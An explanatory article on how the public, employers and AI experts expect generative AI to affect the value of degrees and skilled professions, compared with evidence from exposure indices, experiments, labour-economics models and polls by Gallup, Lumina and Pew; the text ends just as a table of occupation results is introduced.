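# What the public expects generative AI to do to degrees and skilled professions, and how the evidence compares

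## How AI could change the worth of a degree or a professional skill

Generative AI systems, including chatbots, produce text, code, images or other content on request. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made them familiar to the public. It also raised the question of whether a university degree or professional training will still pay off, which earlier automation had mostly not raised for graduates. Earlier machines followed rules that people had to write in advance, so they took over bookkeeping and assembly work long before they affected legal drafting or medical diagnosis. Generative AI learns from examples instead. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that AI can therefore acquire skills that people have but cannot put into words, and clients pay professionals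 for many of these skills.

Pollsters have asked the public, employers, students and experts what they expect generative AI to do to degrees and skilled work. Payroll and wage records show some of what has happened, most fully in the United States. An expectation here means what a person says will happen, not what they fear or want. Comparing expectations with the records requires some labour economics, because a tool that does part of a lawyer's work may lower or raise the lawyer's pay.

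### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. In Autor and Thompson's example, a radiologist reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other doctors, manages staff and documents findings. Software that reads X-rays takes over one of these tasks, and the radiologist's prospects depend heavily on the others.

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Most later studies use the index from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a team mostly at OpenAI. The index is based on the 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model separately rated whether a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, could cut the time a worker needs for each task by at least half without a loss of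 quality that the recipient would notice or care about. A rating of E0 means the model saves too little time, E1 means the model alone halves the time, and E2 means it would do so only with further software built around it.

The main score gives an E1 task one point and an E2 task half a point. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1 and four are E2, therefore has an exposure of (2 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.4. On this measure, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

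Human raters gave graduates' work high exposure scores. Their average was 0.47 for occupations that require a bachelor's degree and 0.41 for those that require a doctorate or professional degree, compared with 0.20 for those that require a high school diploma and 0.10 for those that require no formal credential. Writing and programming skills were associated with higher exposure, while science and critical thinking skills were associated with lower exposure. This pattern is one reason people connect AI with the value of degrees.

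The scores are dated, and some were uncertain from the start. Eloundou and colleagues told their raters to assume a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing of the past year. The half point for E2 is a convention, and the results depend heavily on it. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used GPT-4's original labels to recompute the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. The count is 5.5 million with no credit for software that nobody has built yet, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit.

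Mouchel and colleagues also had seven newer models rate every task again for an AI agent that browses the web and works in office software. In the version of their index adjusted for actual use of the chatbot Claude, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. The overall ranking of occupations changed much less (the rank correlation with the 2023 scores was 0.91). *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less reassuring replication, in which three recent models applied the 2023 instructions unchanged and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix thinking with physical work. The broad finding that desk work is more exposed than manual work therefore looks solid, but the score of any single profession seems less reliable.

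Even a perfect score would not show what happens to the worker. Economists call it substitution when AI does a task in place of a worker, and complementarity when it makes the worker's remaining tasks more productive or more valuable. Both can happen in the same law office. Software can search the case law that a junior lawyer used to search, and the senior partner can use the better research to negotiate a better settlement. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish between the two. It also cannot count tasks that do not exist yet, which have mattered a good deal in the past. Autor and Thompson report that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

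### From hours saved to jobs

Suppose AI cuts the hours a law firm needs per case by 20%, and competition lowers the price of a case by 20% too. Clients then bring more cases, and how many more depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is constant, the number of cases becomes 0.8^(−e) times the old number. Each case takes 0.8 times the old hours, so total hours become 0.8 × 0.8^(−e) = 0.8^(1−e) times the old total.

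For a firm that used to handle 1,000 cases at 10 hours each, the formula gives these results:

| Demand | Cases | Total hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not respond (e = 0) | 1,000 | 8,000 | −20% |
| Responds weakly (e = 0.5) | 1,118 | 8,944 | −11% |
| Responds in proportion (e = 1) | 1,250 | 10,000 | none |
| Responds strongly (e = 1.5) | 1,398 | 11,180 | +12% |

The technology and the exposure score are the same in every row. Whether the firm needs fewer lawyers or more depends on its clients' demand, which an exposure index does not measure. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, guess that demand for programming could grow enormously if programming became cheap, but that demand for advertising has less room to grow. Good estimates of *e* for professional services after a large fall in price are hard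 to find because such falls have been rare.

The example also assumes that firms pass the saving on to clients, which they sometimes cannot do. For example, a market-wide fee schedule largely fixes what German tax advisers charge (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025, *Beliefs about Bots*). Lower costs then do not attract more clients through lower prices. A firm can use the hours it saves only if clients are already waiting. Otherwise, the top row of the table applies.

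A saving of 20% is also large compared with what early users reported. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven Danish occupations in which chatbot users reported saving about 2.8% of their work hours. With 0.972 in place of 0.8, total hours fall by 1.4% when *e* is 0.5 and rise by 1.4% when it is 1.5. Changes of that size would be very hard to see in national employment figures. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2024, so savings could now be larger than the Danish figure.

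### Why employers pay graduates more

The college wage premium is the percentage by which graduates' hourly pay exceeds that of workers without a degree. In the United States, it has fallen since 2022. Economists explain the premium in two main ways, and AI has different implications for each.

On the first account, students learn things that make them more productive, and employers pay for the extra output. Gary Becker treated such learning as an investment in "human capital", comparable to a firm's investment in machinery, and Jacob Mincer turned the idea into an equation that predicts a worker's wage from years of schooling and experience. The investment loses part of its value if AI does cheaply what a degree taught, such as translating a contract or writing routine code, but gains value if AI does the tedious parts of the job and leaves the parts that need the training.

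This is hard to test because years of schooling lump all skills together. In *Augmented Human Capital*, Espinal Maya (2026) separates skills that AI replaces from skills that it amplifies. Using data on 105,517 Colombian workers, he reports that the amplified skills pay better where AI adoption is higher, though only in formal jobs. However, his measure of adoption combines formal employment, education, income and the share of large firms, and includes no data on AI. The result may therefore show little more than that richer parts of the economy pay skilled people better.

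Michael Spence gave the second account in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see an applicant's degree but cannot directly observe the applicant's ability. In Spence's simplest case, less able workers produce 1 unit and more able workers produce 2. An amount of education *y* requires effort and money worth *y* from a less able person, but only *y*/2 from a more able person, who finds studying easier. The education teaches nothing useful. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached a required level *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

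Enrolling raises a person's pay by 1. It costs a less able person *y\**, so they stay away if *y\** is above 1. It costs a more able person *y\**/2, so they enrol if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts people correctly, and graduates earn twice as much as everyone else even though nobody has learned anything.

If a chatbot writes the essays and helps less able students most, so that their effort also falls to *y*/2, the two groups face the same choice. No education requirement can then separate them, and employers have no reason to pay extra for the degree. If the chatbot instead halves everyone's effort, to *y*/2 and *y*/4, the degree can still signal ability, but only with a requirement between 2 and 4, so students would need twice as much education to prove the same thing. A university can avoid both outcomes by examining students in a room without AI.

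AI could also make some degrees more valuable. Noy and Zhang point out that a company's written message used to show that some human labour and thought had gone into it, and that ChatGPT removes this assurance. The same is true of an applicant's cover letter. Employers who stop trusting cover letters and writing samples may rely more on evidence that is still difficult to fake, such as a degree with supervised examinations.

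Most degrees probably both teach skills and signal ability to employers. Either would lead graduates to earn more, so the wage premium alone doesn't show how much each contributes. If the premium fell, it might be possible to tell which had lost value from whose pay was affected. A fall in the value of the skills should affect everyone in a field where AI has made them less useful, including people who graduated twenty years ago, whereas a weaker signal should mainly affect recent graduates across many fields, since employers can judge older workers by their record.

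### Novices, experts and the price of expertise

Professional skill has value partly because it is scarce, and the first experiments with generative AI suggested that AI makes it less scarce. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, and gave each of them two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. For the second task, a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They finished 40% faster than the others, and experienced professionals who did not know who had used ChatGPT rated their work 18% higher.

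The gap between strong and weak writers shrank as well. People who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, but the correlation between the two grades was only 0.14 with ChatGPT, compared with 0.41 without it. Weak writers improved their grades, while strong writers kept theirs and saved time. A third of users handed in ChatGPT's first answer unchanged, and most of those who edited it spent under two minutes doing so.

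Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a similar result in a real workplace, where they followed 5,179 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Brüll and colleagues report that productivity rose by 14%, and less experienced agents gained most. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, adds that the most skilled agents had no significant gain, and that the suggestions led weaker agents to write more like stronger ones.

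Both studies used early systems. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, run with the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, that gave a random group of its chat agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Weaker agents again gained most. The gap narrowed partly because the top fifth got worse, with customers rating them lower and coming back more often with the same problem within three days. These agents handle several chats at once, and they spent longer away from each one when they used the assistant, which Ni and colleagues take as a sign that it disrupted a routine that already worked. The assistant dates from 2023, so the experiment confirms the early pattern in a new setting more than it tests current models.

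None of the three studies measured changes in pay. Noy and Zhang's tasks were also short and self-contained, and required no fact-checking or knowledge of a particular firm. This made them unusually well suited to a chatbot and unlike most of the work of a trial lawyer or surgeon.

In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. Their model's two main assumptions are that workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must do all of the tasks that machines have not taken over. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and their pay rises. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, which increases employment and lowers pay.

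Two American office jobs, accounting clerk and inventory clerk, fit the pattern. Computers took over routine work in both. Accounting clerks mostly lost the simpler part of their job and were left with solving problems in the accounts. Their real hourly pay rose from $13.07 in 1980 to $18.17 in 2018, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding part of their job, such as working out prices, and were left with counting and stocking. Over the same period, their real hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

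Autor and Thompson then tested the idea on 303 occupations over the same years. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, measuring expertise by how specialised each description's vocabulary was. A rise of one standard deviation in required expertise was associated with an 18% rise in wages and a fall in employment.

The model assumes that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's work is above one, an assumption that also matters for the law firm example. Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because clerks became more productive and employers did not need that much more accounting. That would explain the lower number, but not by itself the higher pay. The data also cover four decades of conventional computing, in which machines followed written rules, and the boundary between easy and hard tasks may be different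 for AI.

The equalising studies fit the expertise model better than they first appear to. An assistant that gives novices an expert's answers automates the expert part of the work, and in that case Autor and Thompson also predict easier entry and lower pay for people who already have the skill. The disagreement is about which tasks AI takes over in a given profession, and the same tool can take over different tasks for different people. Automating routine coding gives senior software engineers more time for design but replaces the skill that junior engineers were paid for, so Autor and Thompson expect senior pay to rise and junior pay to fall. If AI makes difficult diagnoses, they expect pressure on doctors' pay, while nurse practitioners could earn more where the law lets them use such tools.

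This all assumes that some tasks remain for people. Autor and Thompson also describe a second scenario, in which machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, so it no longer matters whether the easy or the hard tasks are automated. They cite chess as a warning, because a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone for only a short time.

### What a survey question can measure

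A respondent who says that AI will "reduce the value of a degree" could mean that graduates will earn less, that there will be fewer jobs for them, or that employers will trust the credential less. Survey designers narrow this down through the form of the question, and each form misses different things.

The simplest type of question is about direction, for example whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or no change. These questions are easy to answer but don't show how large a change people expect. If every adult in a country expected employment to fall by 2%, the poll would show that 100% expect fewer jobs, and a reader could easily mistake that for a forecast of massive job losses. Asking for a percentage change solves this, but people who seldom think in percentages will guess more. A third option is to ask for a probability, such as the chance that employment in a profession will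 be lower in ten years. This lets people express doubt, and over many questions a researcher can check whether events that people called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

Predictions about AI's effect on jobs can depend on the time horizon. Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. Respondents would have trouble expressing that view in a poll that doesn't specify a date.

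Survey answers also depend on whose job the question is about. If one job in ten disappears, all ten workers can correctly predict an overall decline, and nine of them can correctly say that their own job is safe. Even more workers can be right on both counts if firms shrink by hiring fewer beginners, because the people who lose out do not yet hold the jobs that the survey asks about. US payroll data on young workers in occupations exposed to AI suggest that some firms may be doing this.

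Some questions are about the technology rather than the labour market. Brüll and colleagues asked German tax advisers what percentage of the core activities in four tax occupations could be automated as of 2024, and asked separately about hiring plans. An employer can give a high percentage and still plan to hire, because the share of work that could be automated, like an exposure score, is not a forecast of employment.

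Survey answers also change with recent experience. Noy and Zhang's participants were both more worried and more excited about how AI would affect their occupation right after using ChatGPT, which many were trying for the first time, but both effects had disappeared two weeks later.

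## Whether AI will make degrees less important, according to the public and employers

In June 2026, the American polling company Gallup asked US adults its first question about AI and degrees, which was whether college degrees will become more or less important over the next five years as AI becomes more widely used. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Higher Education Slips Back Slightly* reports that 46% expected degrees to become less important, 20% expected them to become more important, and 33% expected no change. Most of those who expected degrees to lose importance said "somewhat less" (29%) rather than "much less" (17%). Those who expected degrees to gain importance divided more evenly between "somewhat more" (9%) and "much more" (11%).

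The question is clear about the period but not about whether a degree would be important for pay, for getting hired or for something else. The wording also allows for causes other than AI. For example, someone could answer "less important" because they think tuition costs too much.

Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone in all 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1 and 15 June, using randomly generated landline and mobile numbers (*June Wave 1*, 2026). This is a probability sample, a random draw from the population that lets pollsters estimate their error. The margin of error for the full sample is four percentage points, so the pessimists' 26-point lead is too large to be explained by sampling error.

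People with less confidence in colleges were more likely to expect degrees to become less important. Among adults with very little or no confidence in higher education, 64% expected this, compared with 32% of those with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence. The totals imply about 48% for those with "some" confidence. A low opinion of colleges may lead people to expect the worst from AI, or worry about AI may have lowered their opinion of colleges, and a single poll can't separate the two. Even in the most confident group, only 29% thought degrees would become more important.

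The difference by education is smaller. Of adults without a college degree, 49% expected degrees to become less important, compared with 39% of graduates. A rough calculation puts the margin of error on that difference at about eight points, so the gap is probably real but could be much narrower than ten points. The two groups were almost equally likely to say "more important" (20% and 21%), so the gap arises because more graduates expected no change.

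### What employers expect

In August 2026, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 2,500 people who make hiring decisions in the United States. Lumina, which focuses on higher education and workforce training, also sponsored the June poll. The employers' answers were nearly the reverse of the public's. *Employers' Confidence in Higher Education Undaunted by AI* (Marken and Malek Ash, 2026) reports that nearly half expected AI to make degrees more important in the next five years. *Employers Say AI Will Make College Degrees More Important* (Palmer, 2026) gives the exact figures, with 48% expecting degrees to become more important and 26% less important.

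| Group | More important | No change | Less important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 20% | 33% | 46% |
| Adults without a degree | 20% | about 31% | 49% |
| Graduates | 21% | about 40% | 39% |
| Adults confident in higher education | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Adults not confident in higher education | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| Employers | 48% | about 25% | 26% |

(For graduates and adults without a degree, the "no change" figure is what remains after the other two answers, so it includes anyone who had no opinion.)

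NPR's *Job hunting?* (2026) reports that employers in the information and financial sectors were the most likely to expect the value of college to rise, but that even in manufacturing, construction, and leisure and hospitality, more employers expected it to rise than to fall. *In AI Era, Employers Want Workers With Human Skills* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only 19% of employers who mostly fill jobs that require a degree expected degrees to lose importance, a smaller share than among other employers.

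Gallup and Lumina published more results in December, about what employers look for in entry-level workers. The number of respondents, the survey month and the 48% figure all match those in the October release, so the two releases almost certainly describe the same survey. The December figures therefore add detail but don't independently confirm the October ones.

*AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* (Marken and Malek Ash, 2026) reports that about two thirds of employers said AI had changed what they look for. Employers most often rated communication "very important" (83%), followed by civil discourse, meaning the ability to disagree respectfully (69%), critical thinking (68%) and adaptability (65%). Just over half gave that rating to technical or job-specific knowledge, and 30% gave it to the ability to use AI tools. The share for AI tools was highest in the information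 sector, but still under half (46%).

Employers may value AI skills more than the low rating suggests. *AI is changing what employers hire for* (2026) reports that some employers, answering in their own words, wanted basic familiarity with the tools, while others wanted people who could check a tool's output for errors. Courtney Brown, a vice president at Lumina, told Palmer that expertise in today's tools would soon be out of date, so employers prefer people who can think critically about AI in general. Employers also rated each skill separately, so they could call communication very important without having to choose it over AI skills.

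The scarcity of a skill probably matters more for pay. Although communication topped the list, 68% of employers said entry-level workers who excel at it are easy to find. 48% had difficulty finding excellent critical thinkers, and 38% had difficulty finding people who use AI tools effectively. Critical thinking is both in demand and scarce, which usually raises pay. Brown argues that employers hire graduates because they see a degree as a sign of critical thinking. But if degrees were a reliable sign, employers who prefer graduates should have less trouble finding critical thinkers.

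### Whether the two surveys are comparable

The questions look similar enough to compare, since both mention AI and ask whether degrees will become more or less important over the next five years. News reports of the employer survey sometimes say "value" where the question was about importance, and the two words can mean different things to someone paying tuition. The questions may differ on cause. Gallup asked the public what would happen *as* AI spreads, while accounts of the employer survey describe what AI itself will *make* happen. This difference in wording is unlikely to turn a 26-point majority in one direction into a 22-point majority in the other.

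The samples are much less alike. The employers answered online and came from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteer for surveys and whose answers may differ from those of the population. *AI is changing what employers hire for* adds that the results are unweighted, meaning Gallup did not adjust them to match the real mix of American employers. Such a survey has no margin of error in the usual sense. With 2,500 answers, the gap between 48% and 26% is too large to be due to chance, but part of it might be due to how respondents were chosen.

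The mix of company sizes is one reason to be cautious about Gallup's finding that 60% of employers had strong confidence in higher education. The share was 44% among employers with fewer than ten employees, 70% among those with 500 to 999, and 59% among those with 1,000 or more. Most American firms are very small, so counting every firm once would probably give a figure below 60%. Counting every job once would give large employers more weight. Both methods are valid but measure different things, and an unweighted sample does not exactly measure either.

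Lumina's interest in higher education is a weaker objection than it may seem, because it paid for the surveys of both groups and one produced a result that colleges probably didn't welcome. Older polling also shows a large gap in general confidence in higher education, though it did not ask about AI in these terms. Higher Ed Dive reports that 70% of employers had high confidence in higher education in a survey that the research firm Morning Consult ran for the American Association of Colleges and Universities, compared with 42% of adults in Gallup's poll the same year. The association has an interest too, and the two figures come from different pollsters, but differences in method alone are unlikely to explain a 28-point gap.

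### Employers as experts and as graduates

Employers may know more about hiring than the public does. They decide who gets an interview, and 68% of them said they prefer candidates with a bachelor's degree, ranging from 53% in construction to 84% in the information sector. The October release puts the figure at 80%, but it refers to college degrees in general, which presumably include two-year degrees. An adult who hasn't applied for a job in ten years may not realise how common this preference is.

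That knowledge is about the present, but the survey asked about the next five years. An employer who has always hired graduates may expect to keep doing so out of habit. According to an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) about research on AI and jobs, many employers had not updated their degree or credential requirements and were still "hiring for yesterday's resumes". Only 47% of the employers surveyed agreed that a degree reliably indicates whether a candidate can do the job well.

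Employers are mostly graduates, who would naturally defend their own credential, but a rough comparison with Gallup's June poll suggests that this explains almost none of their optimism about degrees and only part of their lack of pessimism. In that poll, 21% of American graduates said that degrees will become more important, and 39% said less important. The employers' figures would have been the same if they had all been graduates and had answered as American graduates generally do, but they were 48% and 26%.

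Confidence in colleges doesn't explain much more of the gap between the public and employers. In the June poll, 38% of adults were confident in higher education, compared with 60% of employers in August. If 60% of adults had been confident, and people at each level of confidence had answered as before, the share saying "more important" would have risen from 20% to about 23% and the share saying "less important" would have fallen from 46% to about 41%, leaving most of the gap.

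It also isn't clear that graduates defend their credential. In the June poll, 36% of people whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree were confident in higher education, almost the same as the 35% of people without one. Only people with a postgraduate education were more confident, at 49%. Party doesn't explain the employers' confidence either. Three quarters of the Republican employers in the Morning Consult survey had high confidence in higher education, compared with 23% of Republicans in Gallup's 2026 poll of the public.

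A narrower version of the argument is harder to rule out. People who hire others have usually done well at work, and those with degrees may partly credit their degrees for it. Gallup's sample of adults includes graduates who are unemployed or whose jobs don't require their degrees, but a sample of hiring managers rarely would. Testing this would require comparing employers with graduates of similar age and income who don't hire anyone.

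NPR reports another explanation from Brown, who attributes much of the difference in confidence to cost. The public pays for college, whereas employers get graduates without paying tuition. This explanation fits the general distrust of colleges well but fits the AI question less well, because people were asked about the importance of degrees, not their price. It would fit better if many of them used the question to express general dissatisfaction, and the wide gap between confident and unconfident adults suggests that some did.

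### What employers say and whom they hire

Employers' survey answers about hiring don't always match how they hire. In recent years, many American companies have announced that they no longer require degrees for some jobs. In the August survey, 24% of employers said their organisation had dropped a degree requirement, and another 19% said they were working on it. But 71% of those that had dropped one still often or very often hired graduates for the same jobs.

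Here degrees matter more in actual hiring than in stated job requirements, which supports the employers' optimism. But employers reported their hiring from memory, and Gallup did not check their answers against staff records. They may also hire many graduates because many graduates apply. Showing a preference would require comparing how often otherwise equally qualified applicants with and without a degree were hired.

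The same caution applies to a more surprising result. In the survey, 34% of employers said AI had increased entry-level hiring, 23% said it had reduced it, and 42% said it had made no difference. Brown and others have presented this survey as encouraging for graduates, and on this point it is more hopeful than many predictions. But these are shares of employers, and employers differ in size. If 34 companies each hired one extra person and 23 each hired two fewer, total hiring would fall by 12 people even though more companies had increased hiring than reduced it. Employment records are a better guide to the total, and US payroll data on young workers in occupations exposed to AI are less encouraging.

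### Cover letters after chatbots

Employers could also be right that degrees will matter more, for a reason that has little to do with what students learn. If chatbots make other signals of ability useless, employers may rely more on degrees, even though degrees are no more informative than before.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half of all applicants are able. Of the able applicants, 60% have a degree and 80% write a good cover letter. Of the rest, 40% have a degree and 40% write a good letter. Within each group, having a degree is unrelated to writing a good letter. An applicant with a good letter but no degree then has a 57% chance of being able, compared with 33% for a graduate with a poor letter, so the employer should interview the applicant without the degree. Once a chatbot writes a good letter for everyone, the employer can't use letters to tell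 applicants apart. The chance of being able is then 60% for any graduate and 40% for anyone else, so the employer should interview the graduate. The employer also has less information about each applicant, and able people without degrees have lost their best way to show their ability.

Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert tested the first half of this argument in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post jobs and freelancers apply with written proposals. They used a language model to score how closely each application was tailored to the job. Tailoring used to take effort, so employers could learn something about an applicant from it. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with well-tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards.

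Galdin and Silbert then built a model of this market, in which workers put effort into applications and employers judge ability from them. They estimated it from the data and simulated the extreme case, in which written applications gave no information about ability. Compared with the market before language models, workers in the top fifth of ability were hired 19% less often, and workers in the bottom fifth were hired 14% more often. Both figures are simulated, so the drop in what employers would pay for tailoring is more direct evidence.

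The study doesn't measure whether employers turned to degrees instead, which is the second half of the argument. On a freelance website, employers can often see an applicant's ratings from earlier jobs. Someone applying for a first job has no such record, so a degree may be a more natural substitute in that case. Employers could also turn to supervised tests, trial work or personal recommendations, which are all open to people who never went to college.

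The employer survey is weak evidence in favour of degrees. When Palmer asked why large employers prefer graduates more strongly, Brown said she wasn't sure, but speculated that degrees may help them narrow down a large number of applications. Chatbots probably increase that number by making it faster to apply. But students can also use chatbots for coursework, and if a university doesn't prevent this, its degrees become a weaker signal to employers.

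If degrees do gain importance in this way, the public and the employers could both be right. A company that trusts nothing else in an application may require a degree more often, while AI reduces what it is willing to pay graduates. Employers would then be right that degrees had become more important, but a graduate with a large loan and a modest salary could just as reasonably say they had become less important. Neither survey included a question about which kind of importance respondents meant.

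### Doubts about college that are older than chatbots

Americans had been losing faith in college for years before ChatGPT was released. Gallup has asked at intervals since 1978 how important a college education is. In August 2026, 31% of adults called it "very important", 39% "fairly important", and 29% "not too important", according to Brenan (2026), in *Record-Low 31% Say College Education Is 'Very Important'*. Alonso (2026), in *3 in 10 Americans See Higher Education as ‘Very Important’*, reports that 70% called it "very important" in 2013.

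Campus Reform's *Confidence in higher education hits new low* gives three more results from the same series: 75% in 2010, 53% in 2019 and 35% in 2025. Half of the 44-point fall since 2010 happened by 2019, about three years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The figure fell another 18 points between 2019 and 2025, a period that includes the pandemic and the first years of chatbots. These results can't show how much of that fall came before ChatGPT. The four-point drop in the last year could be partly due to sampling error.

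Gallup's series on confidence in higher education has more readings in the years that matter here:

| Year (June) | Great deal or quite a lot of confidence |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 57% |
| 2018 | 48% |
| 2023 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36% |
| 2025 | 42% |
| 2026 | 38% |

Nearly all of the decline in confidence in higher education had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, when few people had seen it affect anyone's job. Since then, AI has improved a great deal and confidence has, if anything, risen slightly. Confidence might have recovered further without AI, but if AI were the main source of distrust, we would expect a clear fall after 2023.

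The differences between parties also point to causes other than AI. Between 2015 and 2026, confidence fell by 33 points among Republicans, 18 points among Democrats and nine points among independents. In the last year, it fell mainly among Democrats, from 61% to 50%. AI affects the job prospects of all three groups, so politics is a more obvious explanation for why their confidence fell by such different amounts and at different times.

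People say much the same when pollsters let them answer in their own words. In June 2026, Gallup asked those who lacked confidence for their reasons. They most often mentioned political agendas on campus (31%), cost (30%) and poor preparation for work (25%). Smaller groups (8% each) named poor administration, poor quality and the Trump administration's interference in higher education. Cost came up more often than in 2025 but less often than in 2024, when 35% mentioned it.

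Only 2% mentioned AI and its disruptive effect on education and work. This was the first year that enough people had done so for Gallup to report it. If Gallup asked the question only of the quarter of its sample with very little or no confidence, that 2% is about five people.

That 2% and the 46% who expect AI to make degrees less important both come from the June poll, and the two results are compatible. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, while the question about AI raised the subject with people who may never have thought about it. Some of the 25% who said that colleges prepare students badly for work may also have had AI in mind without naming it. The most reasonable reading is that many Americans, when asked, say they expect AI to make degrees less important, but that it is not yet why they distrust colleges. AI may add to the distrust among people who already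 thought college was overpriced or too political.

### "Important", "worth the cost" and "worth it for me"

Small changes in a question can turn a majority against college into a majority for it. For example, Gallup's record low of 31% counts only adults who call a college education very important. In the same poll, 70% call it very or fairly important.

People view degrees even more favourably when asked to compare their importance now with the past. Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) found that 73% of adults without a college degree, and 69% of graduates, thought a two- or four-year degree matters at least as much now as it did 20 years ago. These figures include people who think nothing has changed, and the question also covers two-year degrees, which are usually cheaper. People without degrees were slightly more positive than graduates, although they were more pessimistic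 about AI.

Questions about money get very different answers. Gallup's *College Still Matters to Americans, but Costs Are Holding Many Back* (2026) reports that, in the same study, only a quarter of adults without a degree believed that most people can get a good education at an affordable price, down ten points from two years earlier. In an NBC News poll of registered voters in October 2025, 63% said that a four-year degree is not worth the cost, and 33% said that it is. The "no" answer mentioned debt and a lack of job skills, which probably pushed some people towards it, but the "yes" answer also mentioned better jobs and higher earnings.

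Employers also view the cost of a degree more favorably than the public does. In the Morning Consult survey, 73% of them considered a degree worth the financial investment, according to The EDU Ledger's *Employers Express Strong Confidence in Higher Education Despite Public Skepticism*. Brown's explanation would predict this, since people who don't pay for a degree find it easier to call the price reasonable.

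Students are the most positive group when asked about their own degree. In an online survey in October 2025, Gallup found that roughly nine in ten were confident that their education would give them the skills for the job they want and help them get a job after graduation, and about four in ten were very confident. Gallup reports elsewhere that few current or prospective students consider the prices of four-year colleges fair, though most believe that a degree pays for itself no more than five years after graduation. These students came from an opt-in panel, and people who expect a degree to be a waste of money are less likely to enrol, so their confidence is not a fair estimate of what college would do for everyone.

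Someone could hold all of these views without contradiction. Suppose that a degree adds $300,000 to a person's lifetime earnings, and its full cost rises from $100,000 to $250,000. The degree is as important for earnings as before, but the net gain falls from $200,000 to $50,000. It could still be an excellent investment for a student with a large scholarship.

Gallup's AI question belongs with the questions about importance because it didn't mention price or ask people about their own plans. It also asked only about change. An adult who thinks a degree is essential today but will be slightly less so in 2031 counts towards the 46%, as does one who thinks degrees are already worthless. The figure therefore can't show how many Americans would advise a young relative not to go to college.

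## Which professions Americans and AI experts expect to shrink

The American public is more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs for teachers than for lawyers, while AI experts are more likely to expect the reverse. In 2024, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked both groups whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in ten occupations over the next 20 years. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43% of the public and 31% of the experts expected fewer jobs for teachers. For lawyers, the figures were 23% and 38%.

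### How Pew found the public and the experts

For the public sample, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults between 12 and 18 August 2024. They belong to a panel that Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so nearly every US adult has some chance of selection. Of the panel members Pew approached for this survey, 91% completed it, but the response rate is only 3% when it includes everyone who ignored the first letter or later left the panel. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, race, party and other characteristics, which corrects for much of the bias from nonresponse but not for traits that Pew doesn't measure. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points.

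No complete list of American AI experts exists, so Pew built one from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research meetings, to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit in New York. Pew identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. By the end of October, 1,013 had completed the survey, a response rate of 12%.

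These 1,013 people don't represent all AI researchers. They all live in the United States, and Pew's list left out some major research conferences, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning. Two thirds worked at a college or university and only 21% at a private company, although companies build most of the leading AI systems. Forty percent were students, and 74% were men. Pew could not weight the answers because nobody knows the make-up of the profession.

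The mix of men and women in the expert sample affects the results. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half the sample had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of the 56% Pew reported.

The experts' knowledge is also mainly about AI. A machine learning researcher may know how well a model drafts a contract, but not whether cheaper contracts would bring law firms enough new clients to keep all their staff employed.

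### The answers for ten occupations

The table shows the answers for each occupation and for US jobs in general. Nearly everyone not counted in it said AI would not make much difference.

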